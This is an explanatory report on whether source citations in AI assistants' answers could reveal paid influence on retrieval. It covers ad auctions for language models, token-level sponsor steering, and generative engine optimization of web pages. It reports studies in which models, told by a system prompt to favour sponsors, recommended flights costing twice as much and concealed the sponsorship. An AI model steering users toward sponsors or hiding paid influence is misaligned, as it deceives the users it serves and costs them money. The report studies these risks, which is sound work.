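# Source citations in AI-generated answers, and whether they can expose paid influence on retrieval

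## How AI systems answer from sources, and why they cite them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity often search the web before they answer a question, and they attach citations, which are links to web pages offered as support for what they write. A reader can follow a citation to check a statement or find out who made it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also sell advertising in or beside their assistants' answers. Beyond labelled advertisements, money could in principle affect which pages an assistant reads. Whether citations would reveal that influence depends on how they are produced and what readers need from them.

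Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. The model's context is the text it receives before writing, including the question and the fetched documents.

### One shopping question, step by step

Suppose someone asks an assistant which noise-cancelling headphones under $200 are best for long flights.

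A model may respond to a question with an answer or with a request to search. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, describes search as a tool that the model may or may not call, depending on the question. Shopping questions seem to trigger searches far more often than others. In a study of 80 real ChatGPT prompts, *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) found that 18 of the 23 commercial prompts led to at least one web query, compared with 2 of the 55 informational ones. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company that tracks how often brands appear in AI answers, and did not choose the sample to represent ChatGPT use in general. Still, the wide gap suggests that models are most likely to search the web for the questions whose answers sellers most want to influence.

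AI systems usually reword a user's question before sending it to a search engine. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after seeing the first results. It may also use stored information about the user, so that a request for nearby restaurants from a vegan in San Francisco becomes a search for vegan restaurants there. Google's guide for website owners describes a "query fan-out" of several related searches at once. For example, a question about a weedy lawn might produce one query about the best herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals. Those two queries favour different sellers, so the choice of queries partly determines the answer. The headphone question might likewise become searches on price, comfort and battery life,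 or the searches might leave out comfort.

Each query then goes to an index, a searchable store of pages. In the textbook version, software converts the query and every document into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Google uses the ranking systems of its ordinary search engine for this step. The results can contain little text. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists a title, a web address and a snippet of text for each result in its own search tool. For products, Google also accepts feeds from merchants, and OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists prices and descriptions from outside providers among the things ChatGPT considers. Some of what the model receives about the headphones therefore comes from their sellers, even without any advertising.

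Retrieval gathers many candidate documents, and reranking then narrows them down. Perplexity describes several stages of ranking in a passage that Bratseth quotes on the blog of Vespa, a search-software company. Fast, rough scoring methods reduce the number of candidates, and then slower models called cross-encoders, which process the query and a document together, make the final selection. A small change in a score at this point can decide whether a particular headphone review is selected.

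Next the system assembles the context, which is limited because longer contexts cost more money and take more time. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high setting for how much search material reaches the model, but warns that the setting does not guarantee a particular number of sources. Some models can also open a page and search within it. A review left out at this stage cannot inform the answer, however good it is, and readers cannot tell that it was considered.

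The model then writes its answer, drawing on both the context and its training data. OpenAI's shopping page also lists, among the factors behind product choices, responses that the model generates before it considers any new search results. A well-known headphone brand can therefore appear in the answer because of training data. Tannenbaum's second sample, in which ChatGPT answered sixteen questions from parents ten times each, is consistent with this. Four of the questions produced no citations in any run, yet established brands still appeared in the answers. Tannenbaum adds that an answer without citations does not prove that the model relied on memory, because it may have searched without leaving a visible trace.

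The last step is displaying the citations. OpenAI's developer guide requires anyone who shows web results from its models to include prominent, clickable links in the text. These links show only the most relevant references, while a separate "sources" field lists every address the model consulted and is often longer. In ChatGPT, the user sees the links in the answer and sometimes a Sources button that opens the cited pages along with "other relevant links". Answers to shopping questions may also include product pictures and prices. The operator does not show users the rankings, the discarded pages or the reasons for discarding them.

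### What a citation is for

Operators mostly present citations as a way to check answers. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to open a cited source and see whether it supports the answer, and Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* gives much the same advice. If the answer says the headphones have a 30-hour battery life, any reliable page with that figure is enough for this check, even one that had no influence on the model's answer.

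Holding someone responsible requires more from a citation. A buyer who has followed bad advice may want to know who gave it. If the claim came from the manufacturer, a link to a magazine that happens to agree directs the complaint to the wrong party. The operator is also responsible for choosing this page over the others, and an ordinary link doesn't record that choice.

Authors and publishers want credit, and the visitors and income that come with it. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, the president of Vox Media welcomed the product's promise to "better highlight and attribute information from trustworthy news sources". Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, argue that people will have less reason to produce good information if AI systems use it without credit or payment. They measured an "attribution gap", the number of relevant pages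 a system visited minus the number it cited, across about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten pages and cited a median of five. The count treats every page in a system's log as relevant because the researchers assumed the provider had already filtered out the rest. The five missing links may not matter to someone who only wants to check the battery life, since one good page is enough, but the people who wrote and published the uncited pages lose credit and possible visitors.

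A citation is correct if the cited page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also helped cause the model to make it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a citation that is correct but not faithful: a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from that training, and then cites a page that supports the answer.

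A reader checking a claim needs only a correct citation, meaning one whose source supports the claim. Tracing the claim to the party behind it requires a faithful citation, meaning one to a source the model actually used. Fair credit requires faithful citations to every source the model used. Even a complete and faithful list would show only which pages shaped the answer, not why the system retrieved them, which payment could have influenced.

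### The warning of April 2024

Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly, Mariana Mazzucato and Julius Schulte stated this worry early and explicitly in *Monetization Risks in AI Systems* (2024), a submission to the European Commission. As part of a consultation on competition, the Commission had asked how companies were likely to make money from generative AI.

They argue that retrieval is supposed to choose material by its similarity to the question, but nothing in the technique prevents an operator from using other criteria. An operator could run a bidding system and add the winner's material to the context, even when the model already had the answer or an unpaid search would have produced a more accurate one. The answer would then depend, at least partly, on "who paid the most to be included in the RAG", and retrieval could make answers less accurate, contrary to its purpose. Sellers would suffer too,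 because attention that ought to go to the best information would go to the highest bidder.

Strauss and his co-authors had earlier studied Google and Amazon, where in their view paid results had gradually crowded out better unpaid ones, and they expected AI companies to face the same temptation. They thought AI could do more damage, because people may come to trust a fluent answer more than a list of links, and the operator of a neural network may be unable to show that its answer was the best available. But they saw one advantage in retrieval. The software that ranks sources for the model is ordinary and understandable, unlike the model itself, so an operator could explain the ranking if it chose to. Much of their advice to the Commission therefore concerns disclosure.

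The submission warns only of what RAG could do "in theory". Its own experiment compared the links in Microsoft's Bing Copilot with those in Bing search and found unexplained differences, but no evidence of payment for retrieval. Two years later, Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the public documentation of the major assistants as of May 2026. The advertising they found was in labelled units, separate from the assistant's own answer, and they knew of no public system that disclosed an open auction for places inside the generated text. OpenAI likewise states on its shopping page that product results are not ads, and in another version of the page it also rules out any influence from its partnerships.

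Paid retrieval is possible, but no public evidence documents it in practice. However, that evidence consists largely of the operators' own statements, and paid retrieval would be hard to detect from outside. Qiu and Mei point out that if an advertiser's bid were part of the retrieval score, the answer would still read as though no one had paid. Researchers have also designed auctions roughly like those the submission warned about. An independent check would therefore be useful, and citations are the obvious candidate because users already see them.

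### What would have to be true

For citations to serve as a check on paid retrieval, five things have to hold together:

1. The system shows the sources it used.
2. Its citations are faithful.
3. The payment is visible.
4. Someone can find out what the system would have produced without the payment.
5. Someone looks.

The headphones example shows why good citations are not enough to expose paid influence. Suppose the manufacturer pays the operator to move an honest, favourable magazine review from fourteenth place in the ranking to third. The review now fits into the model's context, and the model recommends the headphones because of it and cites it. The citation is correct and faithful, and the magazine may not know that anyone paid. A reader who clicks the link finds what the answer promised but learns nothing about the payment.

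Now add a label, so that the payment is visible. The reader still cannot tell whether it made any difference, since the headphones might have won the recommendation anyway. To settle that, one needs the unpaid baseline: the documents and the answer that the same system would have produced had no payment counted. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as exactly this comparison,

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c),$$

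where *x* is the promoted product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the context of the request and *π* the commercial intervention. The first term is the probability that the system recommends the product with the intervention in place, and the second is the probability without it. If the headphones would appear in 60% of answers with the payment and 45% without, the influence is 15 percentage points. A user receives one answer, generated under the first term, and never sees the second. Auditors are not much better placed, because they would need the retrieval index or the ranking scores, and operators do not usually open these to outsiders.

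OpenAI now describes its "sources" field as a complete list, but it offers that list to developers, and an outsider cannot tell from the list itself whether it is complete. In 2025 data from Strauss and colleagues, the pages in the logs of OpenAI's GPT-4o models matched the cited pages almost perfectly, but 7% of the models' citations led to pages missing from the logs. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trimmed the logs, though they said the models might have produced some of those links from memory.

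A citation can still be useful when some of these conditions fail. A recommendation that rests entirely on the manufacturer's own website deserves some suspicion, whether or not anyone paid for it. But the citation justifies little more than suspicion, because the manufacturer's page may simply have been the best match for the query, or the details may have come from a product feed.

Someone also has to open the links. Strauss and colleagues wrote in the 2024 submission that comparing search engine results takes time and thought, that people settle for what seems good enough, and that platforms can profit from this. A regulator, journalist or rival manufacturer could do the checking instead of the buyer. They have more patience and a better reason to ask the same question many times, but they would also need the operator's ranking data or a substitute for it.

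## How payment can change what is retrieved and what is written

### What the companies sell

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for logged-in US adults on its Free plan and its low-cost Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promises that ads do not influence answers, always carry a label, and stay visually separate from the answer.

Advertisers bid for the space below a response. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, a company sets the most it will pay per click or per thousand views, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click. A "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" then picks the ad. A lower bid can win if its ad suits the conversation better, and the winner pays only about as much as it needed to beat the runner-up. Advertisers can describe the conversations they want but cannot reserve a place in any particular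 one.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ad system turns the conversation into search queries and vectors, looks up nearby ads in an index, and has a language model nominate some of them. An assistant finds web pages in much the same way. OpenAI therefore already runs a retrieval system in which payment affects what is selected. It differs from the system that Strauss and his co-authors warned about in 2024 mainly in that the winning material goes in a box under the answer instead of into the model's context. EconoTimes reports that ad selection runs separately from the writing of replies so that a fault in the ad service does not delay a reply. That is an engineering reason, and outsiders cannot inspect the separation.

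The business has grown quickly since Qiu and Mei surveyed it in May. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can also bid through software from Magnite and PubMatic, two advertising-technology firms.

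Two newer formats bring advertising closer to generated content. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduces picture ads that can appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announces tests of Sponsored Agents, which are business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. The sponsor presumably has a lot of influence over what the agent writes, but users reach the agent through an ad. Neither format lets a business buy a place in the text of an ordinary answer or among the pages retrieved for it.

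OpenAI's rules on what may be advertised have been less stable than its promise about answers. In February the company said that ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health. By 12 August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). Advertisers can do little to verify the system. As of November, OpenAI's system matched ads to queries that it wrote itself and that advertisers could not see (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*). A company that pays for ads therefore cannot tell an auditor which conversations they appeared in.

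For the other large assistants, the documents that Qiu and Mei collected show the position in May 2026.

| Assistant | Commercial content | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (late 2026) | Labelled ads below answers; Sponsored Agents in testing | Ads do not influence answers |
| Google AI Overviews (May 2026) | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | Ads come from existing campaigns and go through Google's existing auctions |
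| Microsoft Copilot (May 2026) | Ads below the answer | An "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the conversation |
| Perplexity (May 2026) | Product cards and purchases inside the assistant | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude, from Anthropic (May 2026) | None | No sponsored links, no advertiser influence on responses, no unsolicited product placements |

Under these rules, OpenAI and Anthropic make a promise about the answer itself, and Perplexity makes one about its product listings. Qiu and Mei record where Google and Microsoft place ads and how they select them, but record no comparable promise about the text. Some products also separate ads from answers less clearly than others, since an ad inside an AI Overview is surrounded by generated text.

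Perplexity has sold sponsored follow-up questions, though it has reportedly phased them out. A sponsored question does not change the current answer, but if the user selects it, the sponsor has chosen the next question and, indirectly, the next search.

### One bid and five reviews

The following example is invented because there is no documented case of paid retrieval to examine. A user asks again which headphones under $200 are best for long flights. The search finds five reviews, scores each for relevance from 0 to 1, and passes the top three to the model. Review C reports that one manufacturer's headphones start to hurt after three hours. Review D praises the sound of the same headphones and doesn't mention comfort. The manufacturer pays the operator, and the payment adds 0.12 to D's score.

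| Review | Relevance | Score with the bid | In the context without payment | In the context with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| C (critical) | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| D (favourable) | 0.70 | 0.82 | No | Yes |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 | No | No |

The model now writes from A, B and D. Everything in its answer may be true, and it may cite all three reviews correctly, but the buyer does not learn about the discomfort, which matters on a long flight. Paying for a place in a limited context also pushes another source out, and a manufacturer might value C's removal more than D's inclusion.

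The size of the bid matters less than how close the review's score already is to the cut-off. D needed a little more than 0.10 to pass C. The same 0.12 would have lifted E only to 0.72, with no effect on the answer. Because scores near the cut-off are often close together, an operator could truthfully say that payment makes up a small part of its scores and still be selling the places that decide an answer. The effect also depends on the length of the context. If four reviews had fitted, the model would have read both C and D with or without the payment, and the payment would only have changed their order.

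A seller might get the same result without paying the platform, by rewriting its own page to suit the system. Both methods change the set of documents the model receives, but the operator changes its own ranking for money only in the paid case.

### The retrieval formula

Qiu and Mei write the general case as

$$P(x \mid u, q, \mathbf{s}) = \sum_{D} P(x \mid u, D, q)\, P(D \mid q, \mathbf{s}).$$

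As in their definition of commercial influence, *x* is the promoted product and *u* is the user's preferences. The query is *q*, and **s** is the scoring function, which depends on advertisers' bids. *D* is a set of retrieved documents, such as reviews A, B and C together. The left side is the probability that the system recommends the product. On the right, $P(D \mid q, \mathbf{s})$ is the probability that the system retrieves a particular set, and $P(x \mid u, D, q)$ is the probability that the model recommends the product given that set. The sum is over every set the system might retrieve.

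Suppose that the model recommends the manufacturer's headphones in 30% of answers when it reads A, B and C, and in 60% when it reads A, B and D. Suppose also that retrieval varies a little from one run to the next, so that the second set comes up 10% of the time without payment and 80% of the time with it. The probability of a recommendation is then

- without payment, 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.33
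- with payment, 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.54

The payment gains the manufacturer 21 percentage points without changing how the model behaves. The model responds to the documents it is given, and bids appear only in the second factor of the formula.

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers: adding a product mention, changing how an answer frames its subject, steering what the user does next, and shaping the user's preferences over time. They place biased retrieval mainly in the second tier. In the headphones case, the retrieved documents already determine whether comfort comes up, so nobody has to insert a brand name. They add that retrieval can also reach into the third tier, because a buyer can only follow up on options the answer contains.

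They find that most proposed auctions concentrate on product mentions. One reason is that an advertiser can count mentions and clicks and pay for each. An operator would find it much harder to bill for leaving information out, such as a paragraph about sore ears.

### The segment auction

Later proposals for selling places through retrieval build on a design by Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*. The researchers, from the University of Maryland and Google Research, start from ordinary RAG and replace the documents with ads. The system divides its answer into segments, which can be sentences, paragraphs or the whole text, and holds an auction for each:

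1. For every ad *i*, the system collects a relevance score $q_i$ and a bid per click $b_i$. The design assumes that $q_i$ is proportional to the chance that a user would click the ad.
2. It draws a random number $\varepsilon_i$ for each ad from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and computes the score $s_i = q_i b_i e^{\varepsilon_i}$.
3. The ad with the highest score wins.
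4. The system works out the smallest bid with which the winner would still have beaten the runner-up, and charges that amount for each click.
5. The model writes the segment with a mention of the winning ad and a hyperlink to it.

With this kind of random number, each ad wins with a probability of exactly

$$\frac{b_i q_i}{\sum_j b_j q_j},$$

which is its share of all the bids after weighting by relevance. Take three ads with relevance scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If all three advertisers bid $1, the ads win 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If the second advertiser raises its bid to $2, the shares become about 38%, 46% and 15%, and the second ad is now the likeliest to appear although the first is more relevant. Leaving the random numbers aside, the second advertiser would pay $1.67 a click, because a bid of that size just matches the first ad's score.

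Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that an advertiser in this auction does best by bidding what a click is worth to it, and that the auction maximises "logarithmic social welfare". This measure balances efficiency against fairness to advertisers, and falls to zero if any ad has no chance of being selected. The design accounts for the user's interest only through relevance, which it ties to expected clicks.

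The five-review example ranks ordinary web pages rather than ads, and it adds the bid to the relevance score, whereas this auction multiplies them. The auction's method could easily be applied to the reviews. Review D would need a factor of just over 1.14 to pass C, and the software works the same way whether the index contains ads or reviews. Users would see a difference, though, because the segment auction at least places a link to the advertiser in the text. Without a label, a reader could easily mistake that link for a citation.

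In experiments with auctions for ads in AI-generated answers, repeated auctions for one ad per segment brought in more revenue, while an auction that placed several ads at once produced better text. The researchers measured quality by how similar each answer was to one written without ads. An operator that runs such an auction can therefore produce the unpaid baseline too, if it pays for the extra computing to generate the answer again without ads.

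### LERA and a design that separates the ads

Vector similarity is a crude measure of whether an ad suits a conversation. A message from someone who does not want in-ear headphones may still match an ad for them, because it mentions the product. In *LERA*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore add the language model's judgement as a second stage. Several of them work at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company.

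In the first stage, a language model condenses the user's question into a few keywords that describe what the user wants. The system measures how close each advertiser's description is to those keywords, multiplies the result by the advertiser's bid, and keeps a small number of candidates. In the second stage, the model is given the original question, the remaining candidates and the option of showing no ad. The system multiplies the probability the model assigns to each option by its bid, counting "no ad" as a bid of 1, and the option with the highest product wins. If an ad wins, its description is added to the prompt from which the model writes the answer, and the advertiser pays the smallest bid that would still have got it through both stages.

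Advertisers can outbid the no-ad option, which limits how well it protects users. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.5 to showing no ad, 0.3 to a headphones ad and 0.2 to another ad, and the two advertisers bid 2 and 1 respectively. Multiplying each ad's score by its bid gives 0.6 for the headphones ad and 0.2 for the other, while the no-ad option stays at 0.5. The headphones ad wins, even though the model scored the no-ad option highest.

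Sun and colleagues tested their method on 100 advertisers that a language model had made up. Comparing vectors alone found the right ad in at most 63% of cases, and in little more than half when the user had ruled something out. Having even a small language model score the ads raised accuracy to 73%. Such a system would show users fewer absurd ads. But an ad that fits the conversation well is harder to tell apart from advice, so better selection makes a clear label more important.

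*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the model writes a complete answer before any ads are selected. An auction then places prepared ads between the answer's passages without changing its text. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the user's question. The operator can screen every ad in advance and label it wherever it appears.

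This design is much easier to audit than the segment auction or LERA, because removing the ads leaves the unpaid answer. It also shows that an operator can sell space inside an answer without letting the buyer influence the wording around it. However, it only protects the writing stage. If bids had already affected which pages the model read, the answer would still be biased after the ads were removed, and marking the ads might even make readers think the rest was unbiased.

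### When the platform pays the publisher

AI companies also pay some publishers for the right to use their articles. Such a licence can change what an assistant retrieves, although it is not paid placement, since the publisher receives the money. It may bring articles into the index that the operator could not otherwise use. A flat fee gives the operator a reason to favour licensed articles, because each further use costs nothing extra, while a fee for each use lets the operator save money by choosing other pages. A contract could also promise a publisher more prominent links.

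If an operator added 0.12 to the score of every licensed review, the arithmetic would be the same as for the manufacturer's bid, and D could displace C without an advertiser's involvement. The unpaid baseline is harder to define here because it could be the same index without the bonus or an index without the licensed articles. The second might well give a worse answer, so a fair test of preferential treatment would keep the licensed articles and remove only the bonus.

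OpenAI's statement that partnerships have no influence concerns product results, and does not settle how ChatGPT ranks or displays licensed news articles.

### Instructions from the operator

Payment can also affect the first factor of the formula, the step from documents to recommendation. The simplest method is for the operator to instruct the model to favour a sponsor. This can take one line in the system prompt, a set of standing directions that users normally don't see.

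Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested how 23 models from seven families responded to a system prompt that encouraged, but did not require, them to prioritise sponsoring airlines. Each model played a flight-booking assistant and had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other. The researchers chose the sponsors at random so that airlines' reputations would not distort the result.

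Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64% on average) than to users who seemed poor (49%). The same instruction can therefore have very different effects in different models, though these models date from 2025 or earlier and their successors may behave differently.

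In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of replies on average and left out the alternative's price in 21%. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus was one of the models least inclined to recommend the expensive flight, but it concealed the sponsorship in 98% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored alternative.

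When told whose side to take, most models moved in the direction of the instruction. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in almost every condition, including when the prompt told them to act only for the customer. An operator that relies on a system prompt instruction to protect its users would have to test whether it works.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They found the same main result. They then added a short request to the user's message and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

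| What the user adds | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and do not discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

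The most effective request combines the table with a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, although the paper's title credits the table. The rule alone lowered the rate for the open-weight models to 2.4%, so it may account for most of the effect there. Adding the table seems to help with the two OpenAI models, where the rate fell from 6.5% to zero. A user who cares more about comfort or punctuality than price would have to change the request, and the experiment does not show how well a table works without a fixed criterion.

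Both studies used language models to classify the replies, and the results depended on the choice of classifier. On identical replies from the open-weight models, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with one classifier and 71% with another. Maier and colleagues at first mistakenly included the model's private reasoning in the classifier's input. The word "sponsoring" appeared there, and the classifier counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. The measured rate of concealment was therefore 3%, when the original study suggested about 96%. The effect of the table request depends less on the classifier, since the averages with the added requests differed by less than five points between classifiers.

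The size of the commission had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model on which the researchers varied it. Raising the sponsor's commission from 1% to 20% changed the model's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, whereas raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. Unlike in an auction, where a larger bid buys a better chance, a mild request produced most of the effect regardless of how much the sponsor paid.

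The model in the flight experiments had both options, so a table could show the user the cheaper flight. A table can't recover sources that paid retrieval has left out. If the user asked for a neutral table of the headphone reviews, the model would make it from A, B and D, and the complaint about comfort would still be missing.

An instruction also adds no source to cite. The assistant could link to a page with the correct price and departure time for the sponsored flight, but the reason for recommending it would be in the system prompt.

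### Steering the words themselves

An operator can influence what a language model writes without giving it written instructions. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) proposes raising the probabilities of tokens that belong to a sponsor's name or product. The paper tests this method on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, and no company has said that it uses the method.

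If $P_t(v)$ is the model's own probability for token *v* at step *t*, the steered probability is

$$P'_t(v) \propto P_t(v)\, e^{b_t}$$

for tokens that continue a sponsored phrase. Other tokens keep their original weight, and the system then rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number $b_t$ sets the strength of the push. With $b_t = 2$, a token that had a 10% chance rises to about 45%.

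AdSteer applies the push selectively. It first finds ads that suit the question and stores their keywords. As the model writes, the system intervenes only after the model has produced the first tokens of a keyword on its own. A small trained network then sets how strong the push is and how fast it fades. This is meant to make the sponsored mention read as though the model would have written it anyway, which may be true in some answers.

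Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini grade the answers on a scale from 0 to 90. One grade was for trust, meaning credibility and the absence of bias. On search-engine queries, the AdSteer versions scored between 77 and 84 for trust, while the four competing methods scored between 34 and 38. The competitors included a method that puts the ads into the prompt and others that insert a promotional sentence into a finished answer. The grader thus rated text as unbiased even though a sponsor had influenced its wording. The scores evidently reflected how the text read, which a human reader would also have to rely on.

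This kind of influence acts on the probabilities, so there is no document behind it, but it can still produce something that looks like a source. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the base rate fallacy, a common mistake in reasoning about probabilities, and how politicians exploit it. The test treats FiveThirtyEight, an American site known for its analysis of polls, as the advertiser. The answer ends with a list headed "Sources for Further Reading" that includes FiveThirtyEight beside Oxford University Press and the Brookings Institution, with nothing marking it as paid.

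## How sellers get their own pages cited without paying the platform

An assistant can end up favouring a seller even if its operator takes no money for retrieval or wording, because sellers write or finance much of what the web holds about their products. Suppose the model reads four pages that praise the manufacturer's headphones:

- The manufacturer's own product page, which an agency has rewritten so that AI systems will use it.
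- A magazine's list of the best headphones for flying. Its links to shops are affiliate links, so if a reader follows one and buys, the shop pays the magazine a commission.
- An advertorial, which is an article that the manufacturer paid a news site to publish.
- A post on an open publishing platform by a marketing firm that the manufacturer hired.

None of this money goes to the assistant's operator, and the retrieval system may have ranked all four pages purely by relevance.

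### Rewriting a page for AI systems

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or altering web pages so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or follow them. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name and ran the first large test. They collected 10,000 questions, attached the text of Google's top five results to each, and set aside 1,000 questions for the test. For each test question, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways. Some rewrites added statistics, quotations or references. Others made the text more fluent, simpler or more authoritative, and one repeated keywords from the question, an old way to raise a page's search ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered the question from the five pages, using either the original or a rewritten version of the chosen page.

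The researchers measured a page's visibility by the amount of text that cited it, with more weight on earlier sentences:

$$V(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s|\, e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/n}}{\sum_{s \in S} |s|}$$

Here *S* is the set of sentences in the answer, $S_c$ is the set of sentences that cite page *c*, |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*, pos(*s*) is the position of that sentence, and *n* is the number of sentences in the answer. If an answer has five equally long sentences, a page cited only in the first scores a little over twice as much as a page cited only in the last. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 100% for each answer.

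Without edits, the chosen page scored 19.3% on average. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%. This result is the main basis for the common claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised the score to 25.2%, while repeating keywords lowered it to 17.7%.

Because the scores add up to a fixed total, one page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the visibility of the page that Google had ranked fifth rose by 115%, and that of the top page fell by 30%. The researchers hoped this would help small businesses compete with large ones, but it would equally help a manufacturer whose sales page ranks below independent reviews.

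Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviews 45 studies and explains that the 40% figure applies only to a page the model has already received. The figure does not show that an assistant would find the page, or that readers would click on it or buy anything. Even the original paper's test on Perplexity, a commercial product, used uploaded files instead of live web pages. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticises the original paper for giving no confidence intervals. In its own measurements of OpenAI's SearchGPT, the interval around a website's share of citations was often 5 to 7 percentage points wide, so a gain of that size could be chance. The advice has lasted anyway, and *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) still calls quotations, statistics and citations the core of the GEO playbook.

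### What later tests found

The gains have mostly not carried over to other settings. Martinez reports that only 3 of 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject produced a significant improvement in C-SEO Bench, a 2025 test. The gains also shrank as more competing pages adopted the same method. SAGEO Arena, a 2026 test, included the search and reranking steps that Aggarwal and colleagues had left out. In that test, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and 6% less likely to earn a citation. An edit that helps once the model has the page can therefore make the page harder to find.

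Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied 468,037 citations in answers to commercial questions. Among pages from the same website, differences in retrieval by ChatGPT's own search accounted for 32% of the variation in citations, and differences in page properties accounted for 2.8%. Pages whose title and paragraphs matched people's questions did earn more citations. Popular additions such as lists of frequently asked questions seemed to increase citations only in comparisons between websites, which suggests that sites cited for other reasons also tend to have these additions. ChatGPT writes new search queries for each answer, so a seller cannot know exactly what its page has to match.

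Retrieval also affects which products an answer names. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) audited three AI search engines and found that two answers to the same question named more of the same brands when the engines had used similar search queries. Query similarity correlated almost as strongly with overlap in brands as with overlap in sources. This is only a correlation, but it fits the view that getting a page retrieved is worth money to a seller.

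*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test, and it used live websites. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of a product page for each, one original and five rewritten by different GEO methods. The versions had the same specifications and nearly the same price. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six pages' addresses and asked for a ranking. The version rewritten by CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text in response to AI rankings, ranked first for 66% to 76% of brands, compared with about 17% expected by chance. CORE led the next-best method by at least 56 percentage points on each assistant, so most of the methods achieved little. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly, usually ranked CORE's version last.

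CORE had an advantage in this test because its final revisions used rankings from ChatGPT. The assistants also received the pages directly, with instructions to use nothing else, so no independent review could contradict the seller. In ordinary use, a manufacturer would have to get its page retrieved and overcome any independent reviews that contradicted it.

The rewritten pages were often less accurate. An automatic check by Kong and colleagues flagged all 80 descriptions produced by the "add statistics" method for numbers that the product's specifications did not support. A human review agreed with the check on all 50 descriptions it covered. If an assistant repeats such a number and links to the page, the citation is correct even though the statement may be false.

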